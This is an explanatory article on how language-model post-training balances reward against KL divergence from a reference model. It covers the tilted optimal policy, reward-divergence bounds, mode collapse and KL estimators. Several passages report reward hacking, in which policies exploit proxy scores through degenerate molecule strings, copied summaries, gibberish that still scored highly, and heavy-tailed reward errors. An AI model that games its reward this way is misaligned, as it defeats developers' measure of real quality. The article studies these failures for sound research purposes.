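# How language-model post-training trades reward against divergence from a reference model

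## What a reference model is and why training stays near one

Post-training turns a language model from a general predictor of text into a system that answers questions, writes code or summarises documents well. Much of it works by raising the reward, a score given to the model's responses. Raising the reward changes the probabilities of those responses, so the model moves away from the one that existed before post-training. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of that earlier model, called the reference model, and measure the drift from it as KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. Reward and divergence tend to rise together, so the practical problem is to get as much reward as possible for a given amount of divergence.

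### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens it has produced so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these steps:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, and running the model samples from that distribution. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so small changes to them compound. If training makes every token of a 20-token response 10% more likely, the whole response becomes 6.7 times as likely.

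Researchers call such a distribution a policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving scores. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), compares the main training methods as different ways of reshaping the policy. From here on, π is the policy in training and π_ref is the reference model.

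Pretraining fits a language model's next-token probabilities to a very large body of text, and post-training starts from the resulting model. This model continues text fluently but doesn't always answer questions. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing a school test.

### Where the reward comes from

Nobody has a formula for a good summary, so developers fit one to human choices. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed paid labellers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They gathered about 65,000 such comparisons. Then they took a copy of their summarising model, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to give the preferred summary the higher number. The product is a reward model. The usual link between its scores and the human choices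 is the Bradley–Terry model, in which r is the reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two responses have equal rewards, people are equally likely to prefer either. If response A's reward is higher by 1, people prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding to the reward r any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that is best under a KL penalty. A reward of 2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

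Training optimises a score, the proxy reward, that stands in for the quality researchers actually want, the true reward. The two can differ even before anyone fits a reward model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model whose summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones in 96% of comparisons. The model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the post 71% of the time. They suspected that labellers had judged summaries mainly by whether they were copied, because that is quick to check. A reward model that predicted those labellers' choices perfectly would still have been a poor measure of what the researchers wanted.

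Some tasks allow an automatic check instead, such as whether the final number matches the known answer or whether the code passes its tests. A reward based on such a check is called a verifiable reward. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a typical set of training prompts for it, made up of mathematics problems and instructions whose constraints a program can test. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, keeps a learned reward model for open-ended quality, which has no such check.

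A computed reward is still a proxy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to write strings that encode drug-like molecules, and used chemistry software to score them. The network exploited the score by repeating the one-letter molecule "N" or writing long chains of carbon atoms, which scored unrealistically high on one of the chemical measures. The researchers had to penalize both.

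### Five methods

Five methods turn rewards, preferences or examples into better responses:

- Best-of-N draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, with no change to the model's weights.
- Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the weights to raise reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β, the penalty coefficient, is the price of divergence.
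- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, widening the gap between them relative to the gap in the reference model.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the responses in a fixed set of demonstrations.
- Distillation trains a student model to match the output of a teacher model, either its sampled text or its token probabilities.

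Post-training methods differ in whose text they learn from. Reinforcement learning is on-policy, which means it trains on the current policy's own samples. SFT and the common form of DPO are off-policy because they train on text from other sources, and distillation can be either. Zhao and colleagues organize their survey around this distinction. Off-policy text can contain behaviour the model would rarely produce on its own, while on-policy training corrects the model in situations it gets into itself.

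Developers often use the methods in sequence. The open Tülu 3 recipe, in the version that *OLMo-Detect* follows, runs SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each stage has its own starting point, so different models can serve as the reference model. Lambert lists the most common choice as the instruction-tuned model (instruction tuning is a form of SFT) and another as an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint, in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

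### KL divergence and its two directions

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, and training moves the policy's probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6. KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a response, averaged over responses sampled from one of the models. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

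Averaging over the trained policy's samples gives the reverse KL:

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) = −0.277 + 0.659 = 0.382 nats

Averaging over the reference model's samples gives the forward KL:

KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) = 0.555 − 0.220 = 0.335 nats

The KL divergence between two models is zero when they agree exactly and positive otherwise, whichever direction it is measured in. Its value can differ between the two directions, so it is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it "KL distance".

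Reverse and forward KL differ only slightly here, at 0.382 and 0.335, but they can differ greatly at the extremes. If training went on until the policy always answered B, the reverse KL would be ln 5, or 1.609 nats, while the forward KL would be infinite, because the reference still produces A most of the time and the policy never does. If the policy instead sometimes gave a response C to which the reference assigns zero probability, the reverse KL would be infinite. Reverse KL therefore heavily penalizes the policy for producing text that the reference would almost never produce, while forward KL heavily penalizes it for no longer producing text that the reference produces often.

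Reinforcement learning nearly always uses the reverse KL as the penalty, partly because it is convenient to estimate. Training already samples from the policy, so the only extra work is computing the probability of the same tokens under the reference model.

### Where the idea came from

The penalty comes from KL control, a method studied in control theory in which a system maximises reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques and colleagues applied it to neural networks that generate sequences, starting with melodies. They trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict notes, used a frozen copy of it as the prior policy, and based the reward on rules of music theory. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI followed that work when they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on a reward fitted to human choices. For continuations with a happy tone, they let the policy diverge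 from the original model by 10 nats over 24 tokens, so a typical token it chose was about one and a half times as likely under the policy as under the original model.

### Why stay near the reference

The papers that introduced the penalty to language models give similar reasons for it. The reasons are plausible, and each has some evidence behind it, but they are best treated as hypotheses.

The most common reason for staying near the reference model is that the reward model is reliable, at best, on the kind of text its labellers compared, which mostly came from the reference model or others close to it. As the policy moves away, it produces text unlike any the labellers judged, and the scores become guesses. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) reports that in early runs the Icelandic policy soon produced blank lines, random characters and broken word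 endings, while the reward climbed and the KL divergence spiked. Researchers use the term over-optimisation for cases where the proxy reward keeps rising as the true reward falls.

This reason depends on the reward model staying fixed while the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues also tried refitting the reward model during training on fresh human comparisons of the current policy's samples, which helped with summaries but made little difference for style. Where developers can keep the reward model up to date, this reason for staying near the reference should be weaker.

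Training also stays near the reference model to preserve qualities that the reward leaves out. The same team asked labellers only whether a continuation was happy or vivid, and relied on the KL penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. When they removed the penalty and used a sentiment classifier as the reward, the policy wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!". Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being random, also produced gibberish. So the text stayed readable because the penalty kept the policy close to the original model, and randomness alone was not enough.

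An accident in the same project shows the limit of that protection. A coding error reversed the reward overnight, while the penalty still kept the policy's output in natural language. By morning the model was writing fluent, sexually explicit text in reply to any prompt, however innocent. Staying near the reference model kept the text fluent but did not prevent training toward the wrong goal.

Staying close to the reference model should also preserve skills that the new reward doesn't measure, which a policy that strays should tend to forget. The melody experiments by Jaques and colleagues offer a small illustration. When they trained a network on the music-theory reward alone, it ended up choosing notes to which the original network gave an average probability of about 0.026, roughly the same as choosing at random among the 38 options. The versions that took the original network's probabilities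 into account stayed closer to what that network had learned from real songs. Whether the same holds for other skills, such as a chatbot's arithmetic, would have to be tested separately.

Variety is the remaining reason. A policy that maximises expected reward and nothing else should put all its probability on the single best-scoring response to each prompt. The penalty works against this, and splitting it in two shows how:

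−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + average of ln π_ref(y | x) over the policy's samples

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. The other term favours responses that the reference makes likely. In the example with responses A and B, the two terms are 0.673 and −1.055, which sum to −0.382. Jaques and colleagues compared both versions of the objective. When they added only the reference term to the reward, the best policy was deterministic and always chose the same note in the same place. Adding the entropy term as well kept the policy spread out. Under the full penalty, the best policy is the reference reweighted towards high reward, also called a tilted distribution, and it leaves some probability on every response that the reference could give. Stiennon and colleagues add that this spread helps training, because a policy that has collapsed onto one answer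 no longer explores. The penalty can only preserve variety that the reference has, so staying near a narrow reference keeps the policy narrow.

The importance of these reasons depends on the task, and recent practice suggests that developers often find them too weak to justify a KL penalty. An unreliable reward is less of a concern when a program checks the answers, because its accuracy doesn't depend on the text being familiar. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert lists 2026 recipes that train without a KL penalty, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. He adds that even without the penalty, on-policy training tends to keep a model fairly close to the reference model it started from. His own team measured the penalty's effects while building TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe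 but also lowered the reward, and the team set β to zero.

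## Working out the most reward a given divergence can buy

Suppose a single prompt has a fixed reward r(y) for each response y, and training can produce any distribution over responses. The highest expected reward at each level of KL divergence from the reference model then has an exact formula. This reward-divergence frontier is a useful baseline for comparing training methods because real training, with its noisy updates and imperfect models, can match it but cannot exceed it.

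### The best policy under a penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises the objective

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where E_π means the average over responses sampled from π. The KL divergence is itself such an average, so both terms fit inside one:

J(π) = E_π[r(y) − β ln π(y) + β ln π_ref(y)]

The next step takes −β outside and moves the reward into a logarithm, since r/β is the same as ln exp(r/β):

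J(π) = −β · E_π[ln π(y) − ln(π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

The product π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) would be a probability distribution if its values summed to 1. Dividing by their sum, Z, makes it one, and the result is the tilted distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting π* into the objective leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence of π from π* is zero only when the two are equal. So only π* reaches the maximum, β ln Z, and every other policy falls short by β times its divergence from π*.

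In the two-response example from the previous section, the reference gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. Suppose B is correct and earns a reward of 1, A earns 0, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies B's weight by exp(2), or 7.39, to give 1.478, and leaves A's at 0.8. Dividing by their sum, 2.278, gives a tilted distribution of 0.351 for A and 0.649 for B, with an objective of 0.5 × ln 2.278 = 0.4116. The policy in the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, had a KL divergence of 0.382 from the reference, so its objective is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.382 = 0.4090. The shortfall of 0.0026 is β times the policy's KL divergence from the tilted distribution, which is 0.0051 nats.

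The identity is also useful when no available model can match π* exactly. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that maximising J over any restricted set of policies selects the policy in that set with the lowest KL(π‖π*). Penalised reinforcement learning therefore fits a model to a target distribution. Lambert points out that this holds only while the penalty is applied.

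### The same formula as Bayes' rule

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as a prior, exp(r/β) as evidence and the tilted distribution as the posterior. To make this literal, they set β to 1 and assume that rewards are never positive, so exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability, such as the probability that a text is inoffensive. The tilted distribution is then the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

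In this reading, Z is the probability that a random sample from the reference is inoffensive. Korbak and colleagues derive J as a lower bound on ln Z. Statisticians call this an evidence lower bound, and raising such a bound is a standard way to approximate a posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a proof for any β and applies it to an agent's whole sequence of states.

The Bayesian interpretation separates the choice of target distribution from the method of approximating it. The reward, the reference model and β determine the target. A developer can then approximate it by training a model's weights or by filtering samples from the reference model. A poor result may come from a badly chosen target or from a poor approximation of a good one, and these problems need different fixes.

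Korbak and colleagues also use the reading to argue that the penalty does more than compensate for unreliable rewards, because without it a model would collapse onto its top-scoring text even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They concede that their account is of little help in choosing settings such as β.

### Setting a price or setting a budget

A developer could instead fix a KL budget, K, and ask for the highest expected reward within it. The answer is again a tilted distribution. To see why, take the π* for some β and let K be its divergence from the reference. No policy has a higher J than π*, and rearranging that statement gives, for every policy π,

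E_π[r] ≤ E_π*[r] + β · (KL(π‖π_ref) − K)

If π stays within the budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so π has no more reward than π*. Lowering β moves π* further from the reference, and sweeping β from very large values towards zero traces the whole frontier.

The inequality also gives the frontier's slope. Its right-hand side, plotted against KL, is a straight line with slope β that touches the frontier at K and lies on or above it everywhere else. The frontier's slope at K is therefore β, which is roughly the extra reward gained from the last nat. At β = 0.5, a further 0.01 nats would add about 0.005 to the reward. The frontier is concave, so each nat adds less reward than the one before.

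With many prompts, the limit usually applies to the average divergence across them. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) sets the problem up this way, and the solution uses a single β for every prompt. The best policy matches the reference model on a prompt whose responses all earn the same reward, and diverges more where the rewards differ widely. On every prompt where rewards differ, a small increase in divergence would raise the expected reward at the same rate.

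### Normally distributed reward

Suppose the rewards of the reference model's samples follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Tilting multiplies this bell curve by exp(r/β). Completing the square in the exponent shows that the product is another bell curve of the same width, centred at μ + σ²/β, so the expected reward rises by σ²/β.

The KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal width is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ², which here comes to σ²/(2β²). This is also the divergence between the two policies, because tilting changes a response's probability only through its reward. Eliminating β gives

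gain = σ · √(2 · KL)

For σ = 1, the exchange looks like this:

| β | Gain in reward | KL (nats) | Average gain per nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

Halving β doubles the gain but quadruples the divergence. The average gain per nat is twice β because the early nats add more reward than the last one.

Bai and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in practice when they trained a chatbot on human feedback, with reward rising roughly linearly with the square root of KL. Korbak and colleagues listed this pattern among those their Bayesian account didn't yet explain. A roughly normally distributed reward would produce it, provided training stayed near the frontier.

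The lower rows of the table depend more than the first on the assumption that rewards follow a bell curve. Only about one reference sample in 32,000 scores four standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who has looked at a few hundred samples has no direct evidence that the curve fits scores that high.

### Right-or-wrong reward

A verifiable reward is often just 1 for a correct response and 0 for anything else. If the reference succeeds with probability p, tilting multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). For p = 0.2 and β = 0.5, this is the two-response example again: odds of 1 to 4 become 1.85 to 1, a success rate of 65%. Many different responses may now count as correct, but the divergence depends only on the success rate s:

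KL = s · ln(s/p) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))

At 65% success it comes to 0.47 nats. With β = 0.25, the success rate is 93% and the divergence 1.27 nats.

Unlike in the normal case, reward here reaches its maximum at a finite divergence. Certain success requires ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats, and further divergence adds no reward. At β = 0.1 the optimum already succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, so lowering β further changes almost nothing. Harder prompts need more divergence to reach certain success, such as 6.9 nats when the reference succeeds once in a thousand tries.

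The same β can thus lead to very different success rates for different models. Dymetman calculates that a target of 90% success needs a β of about 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. He suggests thinking in terms of the target success rate, which is easier to interpret, although a developer must then estimate how often the reference model succeeds.

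### A ceiling on the gain

The square-root law is exact for normal rewards, and for a wider class of rewards it is an upper limit. The proof needs only the identity for J. Since no policy has an objective above β ln Z,

E_π[r] ≤ β · KL(π‖π_ref) + β ln E_ref[exp(r/β)]

where E_ref is the average over the reference's samples. This is the entropy inequality, also known as the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Now measure rewards from the reference's average, so that E_π[r] is the gain. A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, measured in this way, it satisfies

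ln E_ref[exp(r/β)] ≤ σ²/(2β²)

for every β, and likewise with −r in place of r. Roughly, extreme scores must be no more common than under a normal distribution. It follows that

gain ≤ β · KL + σ²/(2β)

This inequality holds for every positive β, whatever coefficient training used, so we can choose the β that makes the right-hand side smallest. The minimum is at β = σ/√(2 · KL), where the two terms are equal and sum to σ · √(2 · KL).

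Mroueh stresses that no algorithm can exceed this ceiling, because σ depends only on the reward and the reference model. A reference whose samples vary more in quality leaves more room for improvement. The same ceiling applies to best-of-N, and *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that this method comes close to the tilted distribution in the limit.

Any reward with a limited range is sub-Gaussian. For rewards between 0 and 1, σ can be set to 0.5, which puts the ceiling on the gain at 0.49 for the 0.47 nats in the right-or-wrong example. The best policy there gains 0.45, close to the ceiling. But many reward models have no built-in limit on their scores, and the ceiling fails if high scores are too common. Mroueh considers sub-gamma rewards, whose extreme scores can be somewhat more common than a normal distribution allows. The ceiling then has an extra term proportional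 to KL, so at large divergences the gain can grow in proportion to the divergence instead of its square root.

With still heavier tails, there may be no limit on the expected reward a policy can gain at a given KL divergence. Suppose a response with a score of one million has a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that gives this response a probability of 0.001, and otherwise behaves like the reference, gains about 1,000 in expected reward for only 0.03 nats. If the huge score is a mistake by the reward model, the gain is worthless, and the small KL divergence would not reveal the error.

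Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the error in the reward has heavy tails, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the base model, even with KL regularisation. They searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails, so the danger is mainly for future rewards. Even with light tails, the proxy can be inaccurate. The ceiling applies to whichever reward goes into the formula, and the true reward can stop rising much earlier.

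### What the best policy does to variety

Dividing the tilted probabilities of two responses cancels Z and leaves

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If two responses earn the same reward, the best policy keeps the odds between them the same as in the reference, whatever the value of β. For example, if the reference solves a problem by algebra 15 times as often as by drawing a diagram, and both methods are correct, the best policy also uses algebra 15 times as often. If the rewards differ by Δ, the odds in favor of the higher-reward response are multiplied by exp(Δ/β).

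That factor can be enormous. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) take a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as a common setting. The odds of the better-scoring response over the other then rise by a factor of about 10⁴³. At this setting the best policy would almost never write the lower-scoring of two good poems, even though few people would trust a reward model to tell them apart by 0.1.

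Their paper concerns mode collapse, in which a policy puts nearly all its probability on one kind of good response. They argue that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers have set, so better optimisation wouldn't prevent it. A moderate β can preserve several kinds of response, but the range of β values that does so may be narrow. In one of their simulations, the response with a reward of 0.75 is about 6.7 times as likely under the reference as the response with a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the policy will give the two equal probability at β = 0.13, and the policy did switch from favouring the lower-reward response to favouring the higher-reward one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

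When all correct answers earn the same reward, "collapse" need not mean that a policy has lost variety. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as diverse only if every high-reward response has a high probability. A policy that keeps the reference's 15-to-1 odds fails that standard, even though its correct answers are as varied as the reference's. If a trained model's correct answers are less varied than its reference's, the tilted distribution can't be the reason.

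Their experiment with a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, seems to show both effects. They asked it to choose 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either answer equally. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run, across several values of β and random seeds, ended up giving only one answer. Most settled on 1, which the original model already gave more often. The best policy would still have given 2 some of the time, though never more often than 1, so the training process must have caused some of the collapse.

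### Why reversing the penalty doesn't cure collapse

A popular remedy is to replace the reverse KL penalty with a forward one, KL(π_ref‖π). The idea comes from fitting simple distributions to complicated ones. When a single bell curve is fitted to a target with two peaks, minimising reverse KL tends to settle on one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads the curve across both. A flexible enough model can match the target exactly, and minimising either KL then gives the same result, so whether the model has two peaks depends on whether the target does.

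A forward penalty does change the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, as long as no response outside the reference's range earns a higher reward than those within it, the best policy becomes

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Equally rewarded answers again keep their reference odds. A reward gap has a gentler effect than under reverse KL, but a small β still concentrates probability at the top. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) puts a number on this. If the best strategy beats every other by at least Δ, the others together receive at most β/Δ times their share under the reference. With a gap of 0.1, a β of 0.001 and a reference split evenly between two strategies, the worse one gets at most 0.5%. That is vastly more than reverse KL would leave it, though still too little for most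 users ever to see it.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method picks a response that is above a quality threshold and likely under the reference model. It then adjusts the rewards of the other responses above the threshold to cancel the differences in reference probability, so that all the responses above the threshold are equally likely under the new target. In the 1-or-2 task, many runs then gave both answers about equally often, with either direction of KL. On creative questions, a chat model trained this way produced 4.1 to 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with about 3.9 for standard training and 4.0 for the original model. However, every trained version scored below the original model on a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning.

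Giving good responses equal probability also has a drawback, because the reference's preferences among them may be worth keeping. For example, if two solutions are correct but one is garbled, and the reward checks only the final answer, the adjusted target gives both the same probability.

### Right-or-wrong rewards without a penalty

Dymetman shows that when β is zero, as in many recent recipes, the objective for a right-or-wrong reward has no single best policy. A model that always gives the same correct answer scores 1, and so does a model that keeps the reference's full range of correct answers. Which policy training produces therefore depends on the details of training.

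Any positive penalty breaks the tie. As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference with its incorrect responses removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. The filtered model is the closest to the reference of all policies that are always correct. In the 20% example, its divergence from the reference is 1.61 nats, compared with 4.61 for a policy that always repeats one correct answer with a reference probability of 0.01.

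When rewards come in degrees, only the KL penalty keeps the best policy from putting all its probability on the highest-scoring outcome. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this collapse to maximising expected reward and describes the penalty as a counterforce that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability. Without a penalty, the best policy then chooses outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.9 would be chosen 53% and 47% of the time.

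A tiny penalty may not be enough in practice, because real models may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman built a small example with three-token sequences that counted as correct if the first and last tokens matched. His trained model chose each token using only the previous one, so it had no access to the first token when choosing the last. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. A model that could represent the target also collapsed at small β when training started from the reference. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

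In such cases the direction of the KL divergence between the policy and the target does matter. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues for minimising forward KL from the tilted distribution to the policy, so that the policy covers every good response. Doing this exactly would require samples from the tilted distribution, so the method approximates it within each group of responses the policy generates.

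In Dymetman's example, the limited model that minimised forward KL from the filtered model kept a wide range of correct sequences, but only about 39% of its output was correct, compared with 35% for the reference model.

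## Measuring how far a model has moved

In the frontier formulas, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is a known quantity. In the two-response example, computing it means summing only two terms. A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so researchers estimate the divergence from a sample of them.

### Estimating KL from samples

KL(π‖π_ref) is a sum with one term for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible responses of 20 tokens, too many to add up one by one. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that efficient exact algorithms exist for some very simple language models, but they don't expect one for neural networks.

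KL is an average, though, and a random sample can estimate an average. Lambert gives the procedure in a few lines of code, which amount to this:

1. Sample responses from the trained policy.
2. Run both models over the same tokens and record the log-probability that each model gives to every token.
3. For each response, add up the policy's log-probabilities and subtract the reference's.
4. Average the results over responses and prompts.

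Suppose a sampled response has two tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.75, and the reference model gives them 0.4 and 0.5. The log-ratios are 0.69 and 0.41, which sum to 1.10, so the whole response is three times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

A single response gives a poor estimate of the average KL divergence. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a small GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews. The model's KL from its reference was about 6.7 nats per response. The standard deviation of the estimates was 3.32 nats with one response and 1.05 nats with ten. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, so halving it takes four times as many.

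### The k1 and k3 estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared several quantities that one could average in the last step. Let ρ be the reference's probability for a sampled response divided by the policy's. Two of his estimators are

k1 = −ln ρ

k3 = (ρ − 1) − ln ρ

k1 is the log-ratio from the procedure above. In the two-response example, where the reference gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, the values are:

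| Response | Policy's probability | ρ | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 2 | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1.10 | 0.43 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | 1 | 0.382 | 0.382 |

Both estimators average to the true KL because ρ − 1 averages to zero. Multiplying ρ by the policy's probability gives the reference's probability, and those probabilities sum to 1. But k1 is negative whenever the policy samples a response that has a higher probability under the reference than under the policy, so a small batch can give a negative estimate even though the true KL is never negative. k3 is never negative because ln ρ is never greater than ρ − 1.

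The added term also cancels much of the noise, because ρ − 1 is positive for A, where k1 is low, and negative for B, where k1 is high. The standard deviation of a single sample falls from 0.88 with k1 to 0.06 with k3. Schulman saw a similar improvement with two bell curves that were very close together. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, while that of k3 was only 1.42 times. At a KL of 0.5, the figures were 2 and 1.7, so most of k3's advantage was gone. His remaining estimator, k2, is half the squared log-ratio and is biased, by 0.2% at the smaller KL and 25% at the larger.

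### When k3 is the noisier estimator

ρ is very large for a response that the reference gives often but the policy has almost stopped giving. If training continues until the policy gives A a probability of only 0.001, the true KL is 1.60 nats. Nearly every sample is B, with a k3 of 0.81, but one sample in a thousand is A, with a k3 of 792. The standard deviation of a single sample is about 25 for k3 and 0.26 for k1. A batch of 100 responses has a 90% chance of containing no A. The k3 estimate is then half the true KL, and nothing in the batch reveals the error.

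The film-review model behaves similarly. Training made negative reviews rare, but its reference still writes them readily. Amini and colleagues found that k3 became very unstable on neutral prompts and on prompts that invited a negative review. When Re and colleagues repeated the experiment, the standard deviation of a k3 estimate from one response was 35.67 nats, over ten times that of k1. The average k3 was also too low in both studies, at 6.28 nats instead of 6.76 in Amini and colleagues' study. They attribute the low average to numerical instability, though missing a few rare samples with huge values would have the same effect.

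Those experiments computed one ρ for the whole response by multiplying the ratios of all its tokens. Training libraries more often compute k3 for each token and add the results, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes. The sum still averages to the KL per response, and the ratio for one token is usually much less extreme. The figure of 35.67 is therefore a reason to avoid k3 on whole responses, but weaker evidence against computing it token by token.

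Token ratios can still be large enough to cause numerical overflow. According to *Dropout-GRPO* (2026), a common precaution is to clamp the log-ratio to a fixed range before computing k3. With a limit of 5, a token with a log-ratio of 8 counts the same as one with a log-ratio of 5, so the logged KL can understate the largest movements.

The samples must also come from the policy. If they come from any other source, k3 is still never negative, but it doesn't estimate KL in either direction, according to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*. In the original two-response example, averaging k3 over the reference's samples gives 0.332, while the reverse KL is 0.382 and the forward KL is 0.335. Shah and colleagues show that even an estimator that measures KL correctly can give biased gradients when used as a training penalty.

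### Using every token's probability

At each position, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but k1 and k3 use only the probability of the sampled token. Amini and colleagues use all the probabilities to compute the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position of a sampled response, then add up these values along the response. The total still depends on which response was sampled, but it is never negative and usually varies less. In the film-review test, its standard deviation was 2.05 nats, compared with 3.32 for k1, so k1 would need about 2.6 times as many samples to be equally precise.

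The gain is larger when the models are close. Between successive versions of a Gemma-2 chat model, Re and colleagues found that using the exact sums improved the estimate as much as drawing 9 to 17 times as many samples. They also disproved a claim by Amini and colleagues that these sums never vary more than k1. In their counterexample, every response has the same log-ratio, so k1 is constant while the exact sums vary between responses. Such cases seem to be uncommon in practice, since k1 varied less than the exact sums on 1.5% of the 4,096 prompts they tested.

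Keeping the full distribution at every position takes a lot of memory. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proposes computing the divergence terms exactly for the k most likely tokens and sampling one token to estimate the rest.

### KL per token and KL per response

Papers and training logs report KL both per token and per response, and the two can differ by a factor of hundreds. A KL of 0.01 nats per token means a typical sampled token is about 1% more likely under the policy than under the reference. Over a response of 500 tokens, that adds up to 5 nats. The usual formula for the KL of best-of-N, ln N − (N − 1)/N, also gives about 5 nats for N = 400.

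At 0.02 nats per token, a 500-token response has a total divergence of 10 nats. That is roughly the divergence of best-of-60,000 sampling, the largest N that Gao, Schulman and Hilton tried in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Short responses can reach the same total with much larger changes to each token, as in the 24-token happy continuations of Ziegler and colleagues, which averaged 0.42 nats per token.

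"KL per token" can mean more than one thing. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and a total log-ratio of 5 nats, and another has 990 tokens and a total log-ratio of zero. Dividing the combined log-ratio by all 1,000 tokens gives 0.005 nats per token. Averaging within each response first, and then across the two, gives 0.25 nats per token. The KL per response is 2.5 nats either way.

An average divergence of 0.01 nats per token over 500 tokens could come from a slight change at every token or from a change of one nat at each of five tokens. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards seems to be closer to the second case. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after such training, using the trained model's responses to competition mathematics problems. The next-token distributions had barely changed at more than 98% of positions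 in one trained version, and at more than 83% in another that was trained without a KL penalty.

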